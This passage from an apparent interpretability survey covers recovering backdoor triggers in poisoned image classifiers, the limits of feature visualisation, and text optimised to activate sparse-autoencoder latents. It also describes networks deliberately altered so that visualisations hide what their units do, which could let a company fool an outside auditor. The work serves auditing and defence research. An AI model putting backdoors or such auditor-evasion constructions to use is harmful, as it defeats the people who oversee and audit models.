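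How the image was represented mattered more than which neuron was targeted. Switching from Fourier to CPPN raised the output neuron's score by 25 points, about twice its lead over the internal neurons. If Casper and colleagues had tried only the Fourier version, they would have found no difference between the targets.

No method worked on the style triggers. TABOR has the best average for these triggers, but its pictures look like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who had to choose an answer picked whichever option the noise happened to resemble, and that this was sometimes the right one. A group shown pure noise would have been a better baseline than 12.5%. The trigger types are also harder to compare because the options were words for the object triggers and pictures for the others.

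### Why the internal neurons did worse

Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. A network generally recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across several neurons, so a single neuron may not represent it. A set of internal neurons also often includes some that have little to do with the trigger, and the pictures produced for those neurons distract people.

The method of choosing the neurons probably added to the distraction. The researchers ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the penultimate layer, and kept the ten neurons whose doubling most raised the target class's logit on average. In ResNet-50 the logit of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations $a_j$:

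$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j W_{cj}\, a_j(x)$$

Doubling neuron $j$ therefore adds $W_{cj}\, a_j(x)$, and its average effect is $W_{cj}\,\bar a_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the neuron's mean activation on the validation photographs. These photographs contain no planted patches or styles, and few contain a fork.

Suppose one neuron responds almost only to the trigger, with an activation of 5 and a weight of 2, so it adds 10 to the logit whenever the trigger is present. If one validation photograph in 3,000 also activates it this strongly, its average effect is about 0.003. A neuron for green, wet skin with a weight of 0.5 and a mean activation of 0.4 has an average effect of 0.2, sixty times as large. The rule would select the skin neuron instead of the trigger neuron. To check whether this happened, one could repeat the selection with triggered photographs. If pictures made from the newly selected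 neurons still didn't help people, the problem would be the use of single neurons, not which ones were selected.

The survey also favoured the output neuron. Its ten pictures were the best of 100 attempts at a single target, whereas the internal pictures showed ten different neurons. If only one of those neurons was relevant, people saw one useful picture and nine irrelevant ones. Some of the internal pictures were plain grey because every optimisation run for those neurons had failed.

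### The output neuron is itself a direction

The poor result for single neurons doesn't necessarily apply to probe directions, because a probe direction combines many neurons and a researcher chooses it for a concept. The equation for the logit has the same form as a linear probe, with the weight vector $w_c$ for class $c$ as the probe direction. The output neuron is therefore a direction in the 2,048-dimensional space of penultimate activations, and it did better than ten of the neurons that it adds up. This is modest evidence in favour of directions as search targets, although Casper and colleagues presented the experiment as a comparison between internal neurons and the output neuron.

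The class direction responds to real bullfrogs as well as to smiley faces, so a search that maximises it may produce an image of a frog. A probe trained to tell smiley faces from frogs would avoid this, but training it requires examples of the trigger, as training the auditing probe did.

The entrants in a follow-up competition ran into the frog problem. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe the contest, which used the same backdoored network and had two parts. Entrants could submit pictures or captions for the 12 known backdoors and try to beat the 49% that people had achieved with all nine methods together. They could also guess the triggers of four more object backdoors that the organisers had kept secret. The results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, gives the ranking:

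| Entrant | Approach | Place with the 12 known backdoors | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Patches from a fine-tuned image generator | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | An optimised patch, captioned and then redrawn by a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Words ranked by concept directions | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Whole pictures optimised for the class | 4 | 3 of 4 |
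| Nguyen | SNAFUE | – | 1 of 4 |

Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to hide the trigger behind the class's natural features. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the pictures, but the tendency remained. Moore and colleagues penalised patches that resembled the target class, and so did Yun and colleagues, who set the new record. The best output searches therefore needed some measure of what the class normally looks like, as well as the output itself.

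The guesses at the secret triggers are in one way better evidence of trigger recovery than the survey, because the guessers had no list of eight options to choose from. Survey respondents can choose "fork" correctly if a picture looks slightly more like a fork than like the other seven options, but such a picture won't lead anyone to say "fork" unprompted. Style triggers remained unsolved after the competition.

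### Concept directions that find a trigger by name

Nicolson's entry is the closest thing in the competition to a probe. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, explain how it works. CLIP is a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space, so that a photograph of a spoon lies near the word "spoon". They trained a linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's penultimate layer. Applied to a word, the map gives a direction $v$ in the classifier's own activation space, with no need for labelled pictures of the concept. The effect of that concept on class $c$ is then

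$$S = w_c \cdot v$$

A large $S$ means that moving the activations towards "spoon" raises the logit for the class. In an ordinary classifier, the highest-scoring words for "bullfrog" include "green frog" and "western toad", and related words like these would again make the trigger hard to spot. So for the competition, Nicolson also computed the scores in an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked the words by the difference between the two networks' scores. Nicolson found all four secret triggers this way: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

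This success shows that concept directions can reveal information about a backdoor that pictures of single neurons did not. The method needed no examples of the trigger, but it did need a normal network for comparison and a list of candidate words. Nicolson made the list by asking a language model for words related to each ImageNet class. A trigger with no short name, such as an odd texture, would be hard to find this way. The method also ranks existing words without optimising any input, so it does not show whether optimising an image along the "spoon" direction would have produced a recognisable spoon.

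In the thesis *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) made optimised pictures from concept directions in an ImageNet network, but as illustrations, not as a test of trigger recovery. Nicolson also warns that concept directions can be entangled. The directions for "red" and "triangle" became more similar as the association between the two in a synthetic training set grew stronger. A search along an entangled direction for "triangle" might well return something red.

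SNAFUE, which compares pictures by the whole vector of penultimate activations, gives a less encouraging result for methods that use many neurons at once. Casper and colleagues added the four true patch triggers to its pool of about 265,000 natural pictures, and SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten in only two of the four cases. SNAFUE starts from patches optimised for the output, and these evidently need not resemble the trigger internally, even when they cause the same wrong answer.

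### Pictures that reveal an abnormal network

An auditor might settle for less than the trigger and just want to know that something is wrong. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 12 normal ResNet-50s, which differed only in their random seeds, and 24 abnormal ones, of which six had backdoors. One of their five methods, called a caricature, uses an internal target that involves a whole layer. Given a photograph $x$, it optimises a new picture $x'$ to activate layer $\ell$ in the same pattern:

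$$\text{caricature}_\ell(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the layer's activation vector, so the photograph itself determines the direction of the search. The other four methods mark the parts of an existing photograph that influenced the network's answer, without optimising anything.

Denain and Steinhardt scored each network by how much its pictures differed from those of the normal networks, relative to how much the normal networks' pictures differed from each other. They counted a network as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network. Caricatures averaged over seven layers detected all six backdoored networks. The marking methods detected between one and four. No method detected any of the three networks trained without one of the classes.

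The results look quite different for finding the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the scores were higher for photographs with the trigger than for photographs without it. Given one random photograph of each kind, the marking methods scored the triggered one higher at least 94% of the time for every backdoor, where chance would be 50%. Caricatures from most layers were close to chance, but those from the latest layer they tried scored the triggered photograph higher between 69% and 93% of the time. Caricatures from that layer alone had detected none of the six networks from ordinary photographs, so they showed the backdoor only when the trigger was already in the photograph.

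So an auditor could use caricatures to tell that a network was abnormal, but not to find which input to worry about. Even detecting the abnormality was tested under easy conditions. For three of the six backdoors, 30% to 50% of the training data was poisoned, and the tests used a dozen normal copies of the model, which few auditors have. Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, and say that failing them is therefore more informative than passing.

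### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Newer work has looked directly for the direction that a backdoor uses. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied networks that cut a picture into squares and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger, made a triggered copy $x_t$ of each clean picture $x$, and averaged the difference in activations at layer $\ell$ over $N$ pairs:

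$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(h_\ell(x_t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

They then tested whether this direction controls the behaviour. In the 33 models whose backdoors worked reliably, adding the direction to the activations of clean pictures sent 93.7% of them to the target class. Removing it from the weights cut the backdoor's success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% while barely changing accuracy on clean pictures. One kind of backdoor, a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, still worked after the removal in one of the three datasets. But a single direction was generally enough to switch a backdoor on or off, and no one had shown that the ten neurons in the Casper benchmark could do this.

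Karayalçin and colleagues also tested whether a search on the output finds the same direction. They changed clean pictures to cause a wrong answer, moving each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for people to notice, and measured how closely the resulting change in activations aligned with the backdoor direction. For two nearly invisible triggers, a slight warping of the picture and a slight reduction of its colours, the changes that led to the target class aligned with the backdoor direction from the middle layers on. For a visible patch, they aligned only weakly and only in the last layers, probably because the network was by then giving the same answer.

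Karayalçin and colleagues favour the explanation that a search limited to invisible changes can imitate an invisible trigger but can't produce a patch. As with Fourier and CPPN pictures, what the search could find depended on the inputs it was allowed to make as well as its target.

They did not run the reverse search, which would optimise a picture along $r_\ell$ to see whether the trigger appears. Even if the trigger did appear, the search would have depended on already knowing it, because $r_\ell$ was derived from the trigger. They leave finding the direction without that knowledge to future work. *FeatureRE*, the algorithm in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), had earlier tried to find the trigger and its internal target together, using only the model and a small set of clean pictures. For each possible target class, it optimises a change to the picture along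 with a small set of internal activations, and requires those activations to have matching values across the changed pictures. The search produces the internal target, so nobody has to supply it beforehand.

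## Optimised images and what they explain about a network

In the backdoor tests of Casper and colleagues, how a search represented a picture mattered more than which neuron it targeted. Feature visualisation of ordinary networks has had the same difficulty since the method began. An unrestricted search returns something like noise, so researchers restrict it to get recognisable pictures, but part of what people recognise may then come from the restrictions.

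*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic procedure, which is simpler than a token search because pixels can change gradually. Let $f(x)$ be the activation of one unit when the network processes the picture $x$. A unit is either a single neuron or a channel, meaning a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture. The program usually starts from noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step up the gradient, with step size $\eta$:

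$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The climb ends at a local maximum, a picture that no small change improves, and another starting picture may lead to a different one.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their score was an output target, the probability of a class. They used an evolutionary search, which mutates pictures at random and keeps the best one for each class. They stored the pictures either pixel by pixel or as CPPNs, the small networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position. They had hoped to get recognisable objects, but most of the results were unrecognisable:

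| Network trained on | Picture stored as | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The ImageNet network's median confidence was 86.7% when it labelled real photographs correctly, so confidence alone could not distinguish the fooling images from photographs. Gradient ascent also produced pictures that reached 99.99% confidence on ImageNet classes, though people mostly could not recognise them.

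These pictures had features of their target classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many repeated the same element, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Nguyen and colleagues think the network is confident about such pictures because a classifier learns only $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of class $c$ given the picture. It divides the space of all possible pictures among its classes, and the region for "baseball" may be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. A model that also computed $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself, could flag these pictures as unlikely.

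They also retrained the ImageNet network with the fooling images as an extra class, to make it harder to fool. The network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But it also assigned the new class to 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures that people had bred on a website, so it had evidently learned to detect the drawing style. With handwritten digits, the search still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

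### What each regulariser adds

Internal targets have the same problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, maximised units inside GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also known as Inception-V1, and without restrictions got noise and fine repetitive patterns. They suspect that part of the cause lies in layers that move across the picture several pixels at a time, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get recognisable pictures, researchers add a regulariser $R$ with some weight $\lambda$:

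$$x^* = \arg\max_x\; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

In practice, many regularisers are edits to the picture between steps, which have a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several to make pictures more recognisable than earlier ones. These edits lower the score somewhat. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank all pixel values slightly at every step, average confidence fell to 98.6%. With stronger blurring and smaller steps, many classes never reached 99%, although some of the pictures became clearer. A clear picture is therefore often a worse solution to the original search problem, and its clarity comes from something other than the score.

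The simplest regularisers penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. One version adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

Blurring the picture after every step works in much the same way. Both methods make the picture smooth, whether or not the unit responds to smoothness, and they remove real edges along with the noise. A filter that blurs everything except strong edges keeps more detail, but the filter then determines which edges remain.

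Random transformations are a different kind of regulariser. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. The search then in effect maximises the average activation over many slightly moved copies. Noise that depends on exact pixel positions no longer raises this average much, but an eye or a wheel still does. Using this regulariser means assuming that whatever matters to the network survives a small shift. That is reasonable for objects, but a search for a backdoor could miss a trigger that is a faint pattern at fixed pixels.

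The Fourier method in the backdoor benchmark, which stores the picture as a sum of waves, is a less obvious case. Olah and colleagues scale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy and remove the usual correlations between colours. This leaves the maxima where they were but changes the direction of steepest ascent, so it can change which maximum the search reaches. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

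The strongest regularisers are learned priors. A researcher trains a generator $G$ on photographs, so that it turns a short code $z$ into a realistic picture, and then searches over codes for the highest $f(G(z))$. Another option is to add an estimate of $\log p(x)$ to the score. If the target is the log-probability of class $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log p(x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c)$$

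The last term is the same for every picture, so the search looks for the most likely picture of the class. The result may be photorealistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. Suppose a unit responds only to green, wet skin, and only frogs have such skin in the generator's training images. The search will return a whole frog, including eyes and legs that have no effect on the unit, and a viewer will conclude that the unit detects frogs.

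The choice of output score also affects the pictures. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising a class's logit than by maximising its probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, but they think probabilities may also just be harder to optimise. If the usual explanation is right, a logit difference like the one in the language-model searches has a similar weakness, because lowering the logit of the normal answer raises the difference.

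Regularisers developed for older networks don't always work on newer ones. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) show that two widely used methods fill the picture with repeated patterns on modern networks, including vision transformers. Their own method optimises a picture until its activations have a similar distribution to those of real reference pictures, rather than maximising an activation. It sorts the activations in each channel for both and penalises the difference between values of equal rank. This discourages pictures that activate a channel everywhere, for example by repeating ears, unless the reference pictures do the same. For internal units, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that background grass does not appear in a picture meant to explain a beak detector.

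Görgün and colleagues report that people found these pictures easier to understand, including in a user study. But much of the content comes from the reference pictures, which are random photographs of the class for an output class, and the real image patches that activate the unit most for an internal unit. In a backdoored network where a smiley face causes the answer "bullfrog", the reference pictures would show frogs, so the method would probably draw a frog rather than the smiley face. The method may therefore be a poor way to look for a trigger, even if it explains ordinary behaviour well.

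### Whether people learn more from optimised pictures

A picture can look meaningful without helping anyone predict what the network does. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well pictures help people predict the activations of units in GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then had to say which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference pictures were either optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues or taken from ImageNet.

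The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures and 92% of the time with natural ones. Guessing would give 50%. They were also several seconds faster with the natural pictures. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider: 72% with optimised pictures and 91% with natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that Olah and colleagues had picked for their clarity gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

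This test favours natural pictures because the photographs in the question are also natural. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks treat natural inputs. They also chose photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activation, so both percentages are probably higher than they would be for typical photographs.

Optimised pictures might still be better than photographs at showing what causes an activation. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually contain the rest of the dog, and Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates the features that cause an activation from those that merely occur with them. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square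 over a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

Five groups of 50 people were tested, four with different kinds of reference pictures and one with none. People who saw optimised pictures were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw natural pictures, a mixture of the two, or natural pictures blurred outside the important patch were right 66% to 67% of the time. People who saw no reference pictures scored 60%. Two simple rules that ignore the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, scored 63%. The optimised pictures therefore added some information, but no more than ordinary photographs, and the experiment did not show their claimed advantage in revealing causes. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that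 a square of fixed size is a crude way to hide part of an image, since it can't neatly cover an eye and leave the rest of the face visible.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Natural pictures helped more than optimised ones for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and optimised pictures tended to help less for more accurate networks.

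All three studies concern features that ordinary photographs contain. Someone looking for a hidden behaviour may not have photographs of its trigger, so natural examples can do best in all three studies and still fail to reveal a backdoor.

### Networks altered to show false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the optimised picture of a unit is unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. They began with two units of GoogLeNet, say $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for a natural picture and 0 for one from any stage of an optimisation. With a very large constant $k$, they combined these into a new unit:

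$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$. The first term becomes $\max(0, D - k)$, which is zero, and the second becomes $F$, so the unit responds to feathers. During an optimisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and the first becomes $D$. The gradient then comes only from the doughnut unit, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer and could swap the pictures around or replace them with the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time, and its errors caused the small loss. A search that starts from noise never passes through anything that looks like a photograph, so the classifier can easily tell the search's images from photographs.

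A second method, which needs no classifier, exploits the fact that optimised pictures usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units with a threshold so high that photographs never reached it. These units stay inactive in normal use but determine the picture that a visualisation produces. In a ResNet-50, the added units made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. The method also worked when the optimisation started from a photograph.

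Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately, and Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be a plausible threat. The threat matters most when an outside auditor examines a company's model. An auditor who knew about one of these methods could look for it, but the company could then try another.

### Whether optimised pictures take the same path as photographs

Nobody had tampered with the network in the next experiment. If an optimised picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, Geirhos and colleagues reasoned, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats. They tested this for ten random classes in GoogLeNet, with ten optimised pictures for each. In every layer they computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the activations that two pictures cause, and rescaled it:

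$$s = \frac{\rho(\text{cat photo, optimised cat}) - \rho(\text{cat photo, other photo})}{\rho(\text{cat photo, cat photo}) - \rho(\text{cat photo, other photo})}$$

A score of 1 means that an optimised cat image is as similar to a cat photograph as another cat photograph is. A score of 0 means it is only as similar as a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Different textures or edges might be harmless in the earliest layers, but units in the middle of the network are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and an optimised image of a cat should have those parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural pictures.

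The conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports. Looking unlike a photograph could lower an optimised cat's similarity score while having fur could raise it, and the two effects might cancel out to give a score near 0. Comparing optimised cats with photographs of aeroplanes would help to separate these effects, but the researchers don't report that comparison. They did check whether unfamiliar content could explain the low similarity, using photographs of things that are not in ImageNet's classes. In most layers, two such photographs of the same thing were still far more similar to each other than optimised pictures were to photographs. Unfamiliar content is therefore an unlikely explanation, although this check used only photographs.

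Passing the test would not prove much either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A strong learned prior could produce a realistic picture of a cow on grass. The picture would pass the test because it would activate the same neurons as the photographs, but it could lead readers to think the unit responds to cows.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

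Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what anyone could learn from an ideal visualisation. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from pictures to numbers between 0 and 1. The visualisation $\Phi(f)$ consists of the pictures that activate the unit most and least, $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$, and their activations. A person then uses some rule $D$ to predict $f(x)$ for other pictures.

With no insight at all, one can always guess the midpoint between the two activations and be wrong by at most half the range. The theorem is that no rule guarantees anything better. For every rule $D$ and every unit $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with the same visualisation, for which

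$$\max_x\, \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A one-pixel picture illustrates the proof. Suppose the activation is 0 when the pixel is black ($x = 0$) and 1 when it is white ($x = 1$). One function might stay at 0 until the pixel is half bright and then rise steadily to 1. Another might rise to 1 by the halfway point and stay there. Both have the same visualisation, but at $x = 0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction for that point is off by at least half the range for at least one of them.

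The result holds for neural networks in general and for functions that only increase or only decrease. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error is smaller but still a quarter of the range. A guarantee becomes possible if one knows much more about the function, for instance that it is a straight line with a single input. Knowing that the activation can't change quickly between similar pictures may at least make it possible to tell whether a new picture's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

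The theorem assumes that visualisation finds the true maximum and minimum, which is optimistic because gradient ascent finds only local ones. But the theorem is also pessimistic, since it considers the worst possible function and picture. Trained networks and ordinary photographs need not be the worst case, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. Whether normal training tends to produce well-behaved units is an open question. In a preliminary test on 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues found that people understood a unit somewhat better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of straightness showed no relation.

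According to Geirhos and colleagues, the argument also applies to the dataset pictures that activate a unit most, so it is not a reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. It does not affect elicitation, because it limits only what an optimised input can show about all untried inputs.

### Forming hypotheses, and networks that give clearer pictures

Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for exploration, provided that researchers confirm what they find by other means. For example, Olah and colleagues optimised a picture for one GoogLeNet unit, and it looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then optimised several pictures together, adding a term to the score that rewarded differences between them, and some of the new pictures had no eyes. This suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit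 most strongly were broadly consistent with this, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The same technique revealed a unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars, which no single picture could have summarised fairly. However, the extra term can also add unrelated details, including eyes.

The network itself can also be easier to visualise. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used networks that had gone through adversarial training. At every training step, a program looks for the small change $\delta$ to the picture that increases the network's error $L$ most, and the network learns to give the right answer $y$ anyway:

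$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed. The researchers then maximised single neurons in the penultimate layer without a regulariser. In a standard ResNet-50, the result often looked like the starting picture or contained unidentifiable patterns. In the adversarially trained one, the result contained recognisable features. Maximising a given neuron produced the same concept from different starting pictures, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

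This is the best evidence that an optimised picture can be clear because of the network, since the search used no image prior. In their comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimised pictures helped people significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with the standard one, although natural pictures were still far better. Adversarial training does not protect against tampering. Geirhos and colleagues used silent units to make the optimised pictures for one layer of such a network nearly identical, and the network's accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

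An auditor who wants clear pictures from a suspect model that has not been adversarially trained would have to retrain it first. The pictures would then come from the retrained model, and the retraining may have changed or removed the hidden behaviour.

### What carries over to text

The problem of the prior carries over most directly to text. Text searches often use a fluency penalty, and the language model that measures fluency can add meaning to the prompt, just as an image generator can add a frog to a picture. If a neuron responds to the single word "loan", a fluent prompt optimised for that neuron may well be a sensible sentence about a bank, and a reader might conclude that the neuron responds to finance in general. To check, one can remove or replace words one at a time and measure the activation again, much as Nguyen and colleagues deleted repeated elements from their pictures.

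The image experiments don't test language models, but someone could probably build the fooling circuit for one as well. The circuit needs only a classifier that separates ordinary inputs from optimised ones, and the gibberish that GCG produces should be easy to recognise. Fluent prompts would be harder to separate from ordinary inputs, and prompts from real users would be harder still.

The image regularisers have no exact counterpart in text. Blurring needs values that can change gradually, which words don't have, and a sentence can't be rotated. Rewording a prompt or putting other text around it is perhaps the closest equivalent to a random shift, but rewording can change the meaning, while moving a photograph a few pixels does not. The percentages from the human studies don't transfer either, because people can compare nine pictures at a glance, whereas nine odd prompts take much longer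 to read and may have less obviously in common.

Geirhos and colleagues proved their theorem for continuous inputs, so the proof doesn't directly apply to text. The same difficulty still arises with text, because a neuron can have the same most and least activating prompts in two language models but respond differently to the prompts in between.

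## Text optimised to activate a known internal feature

Feature visualisation in a language model optimises a text, rather than an image, to activate a target, usually a neuron or SAE latent. Researchers use it to study what the target represents, not to find misbehaviour, so they only need to support a claim about representation. They can partly check that claim against real passages that activate the same target.

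In 2024, Thompson and colleagues optimised readable text to activate chosen internal features, which they called fluent dreaming. Earlier attempts optimised continuous vectors and then replaced each one with the nearest real token, which could lose much of the activation. Their method, EPO, searches over real tokens throughout. On the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", its prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than similarly fluent passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

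A neuron in layer 3 was harder to interpret. Even its strongest prompts mixed words like "modules" and "subsystem" with list numbers such as "1:" and the word "depending". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things in this way, and Thompson and colleagues suggested SAE latents as better targets. A sparse autoencoder computes a latent much as a probe computes its score:

$$f_i(x) = \phi\big(w_i \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x) + b_i\big)$$

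Here $w_i$ is a direction in activation space, $b_i$ is a constant and $\phi$ sets small values to zero. A latent fires when the result is above zero. The autoencoder learns its directions without labelled examples, by reconstructing the model's activations from a few latents at a time. Somebody then has to work out what each latent responds to.

### Activating 205 latents with fluent text

Graham and colleagues' benchmark has a task for this, with 205 latents that they picked by hand from the later layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They left out latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. They graded the rest as low, medium or high on three properties: how often the latent fires, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or whole passages (as a latent for French text would). The 205 latents cover all 27 combinations.

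They also built two variants of EPO that are meant to get stuck less often. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds its rewrites to the pool. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, plus roughly a quarter of the others, chosen at random. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps mid-sentence, then rewrites the rest.

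The score is the activation divided by the highest activation among corpus passages on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. A text that scores 1 therefore ties with the strongest passage. These are the results for the 102 Gemma latents, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9:

| Method | Mean score | Latents on which it beat the corpus passages |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
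| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| Corpus passages | 0.85 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |

The variants improve only modestly on plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting got a higher activation than EPO on 60% of the latents, with a confidence interval whose lower bound is 50.5%. GPT-4o did badly even though it had the corpus passages and Neuronpedia's description of the latent. But it received no scores for its attempts, whereas EPO scored every candidate, so a language model that could test and revise its texts might do much better.

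One latent fires mostly on the number "1", but its published description misled GPT-4o. EPO did not use a description, and its prompts activated the latent strongly. For another latent, the corpus passages suggested recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations by naming famous people from the past.

Language models write these descriptions, and two models sometimes describe the same latent differently. For latent 1633 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists "sections related to system specifications and job details" from one model and "details and labels" from another. The ten tokens that the latent promotes most all contain a colon, which fits the second description better.

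The mean scores probably overstate the gain for a typical latent. By definition, no corpus passage should score above 1, yet one scored 35.4. The reference value for that latent must have been too low, which would also inflate the scores of optimised texts. A few extreme values can also dominate a mean. Graham and colleagues give medians only for another version of the task, which scores the average activation over a whole text. In that version, EPO's mean was 17.6 and its median was 4.1. The win rates are more reliable because both methods share the same reference value for each latent, so any error in it cancels out.

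### ADAPT and the noisy gradient

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared four search methods on 486 latents of Gemma-2-2B. They took the first 1,000 latents in each of six layers, computed the same three properties by formula and sampled evenly from the 27 combinations. (They write that they took four latents from each, but 486 works out only with three.) For example, they define locality as

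$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}}$$

where $a_i^{(j)}$ is the latent's activation on token $i$ of corpus passage $j$. A value near 1 means that a single token accounts for nearly all of the activation.

The paper's own method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts one token at a time from tokens with high probability under the model, and keeps the prompts that activate the latent most. It then edits these prompts by swapping tokens, choosing at random between swaps guided by gradients and swaps for likely tokens. It maintains three separate groups of prompts so that one early success can't displace all the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents and a higher one than EPO on 78.6%. It beat BEAST, which appends likely tokens without using gradients, on 84.0%.

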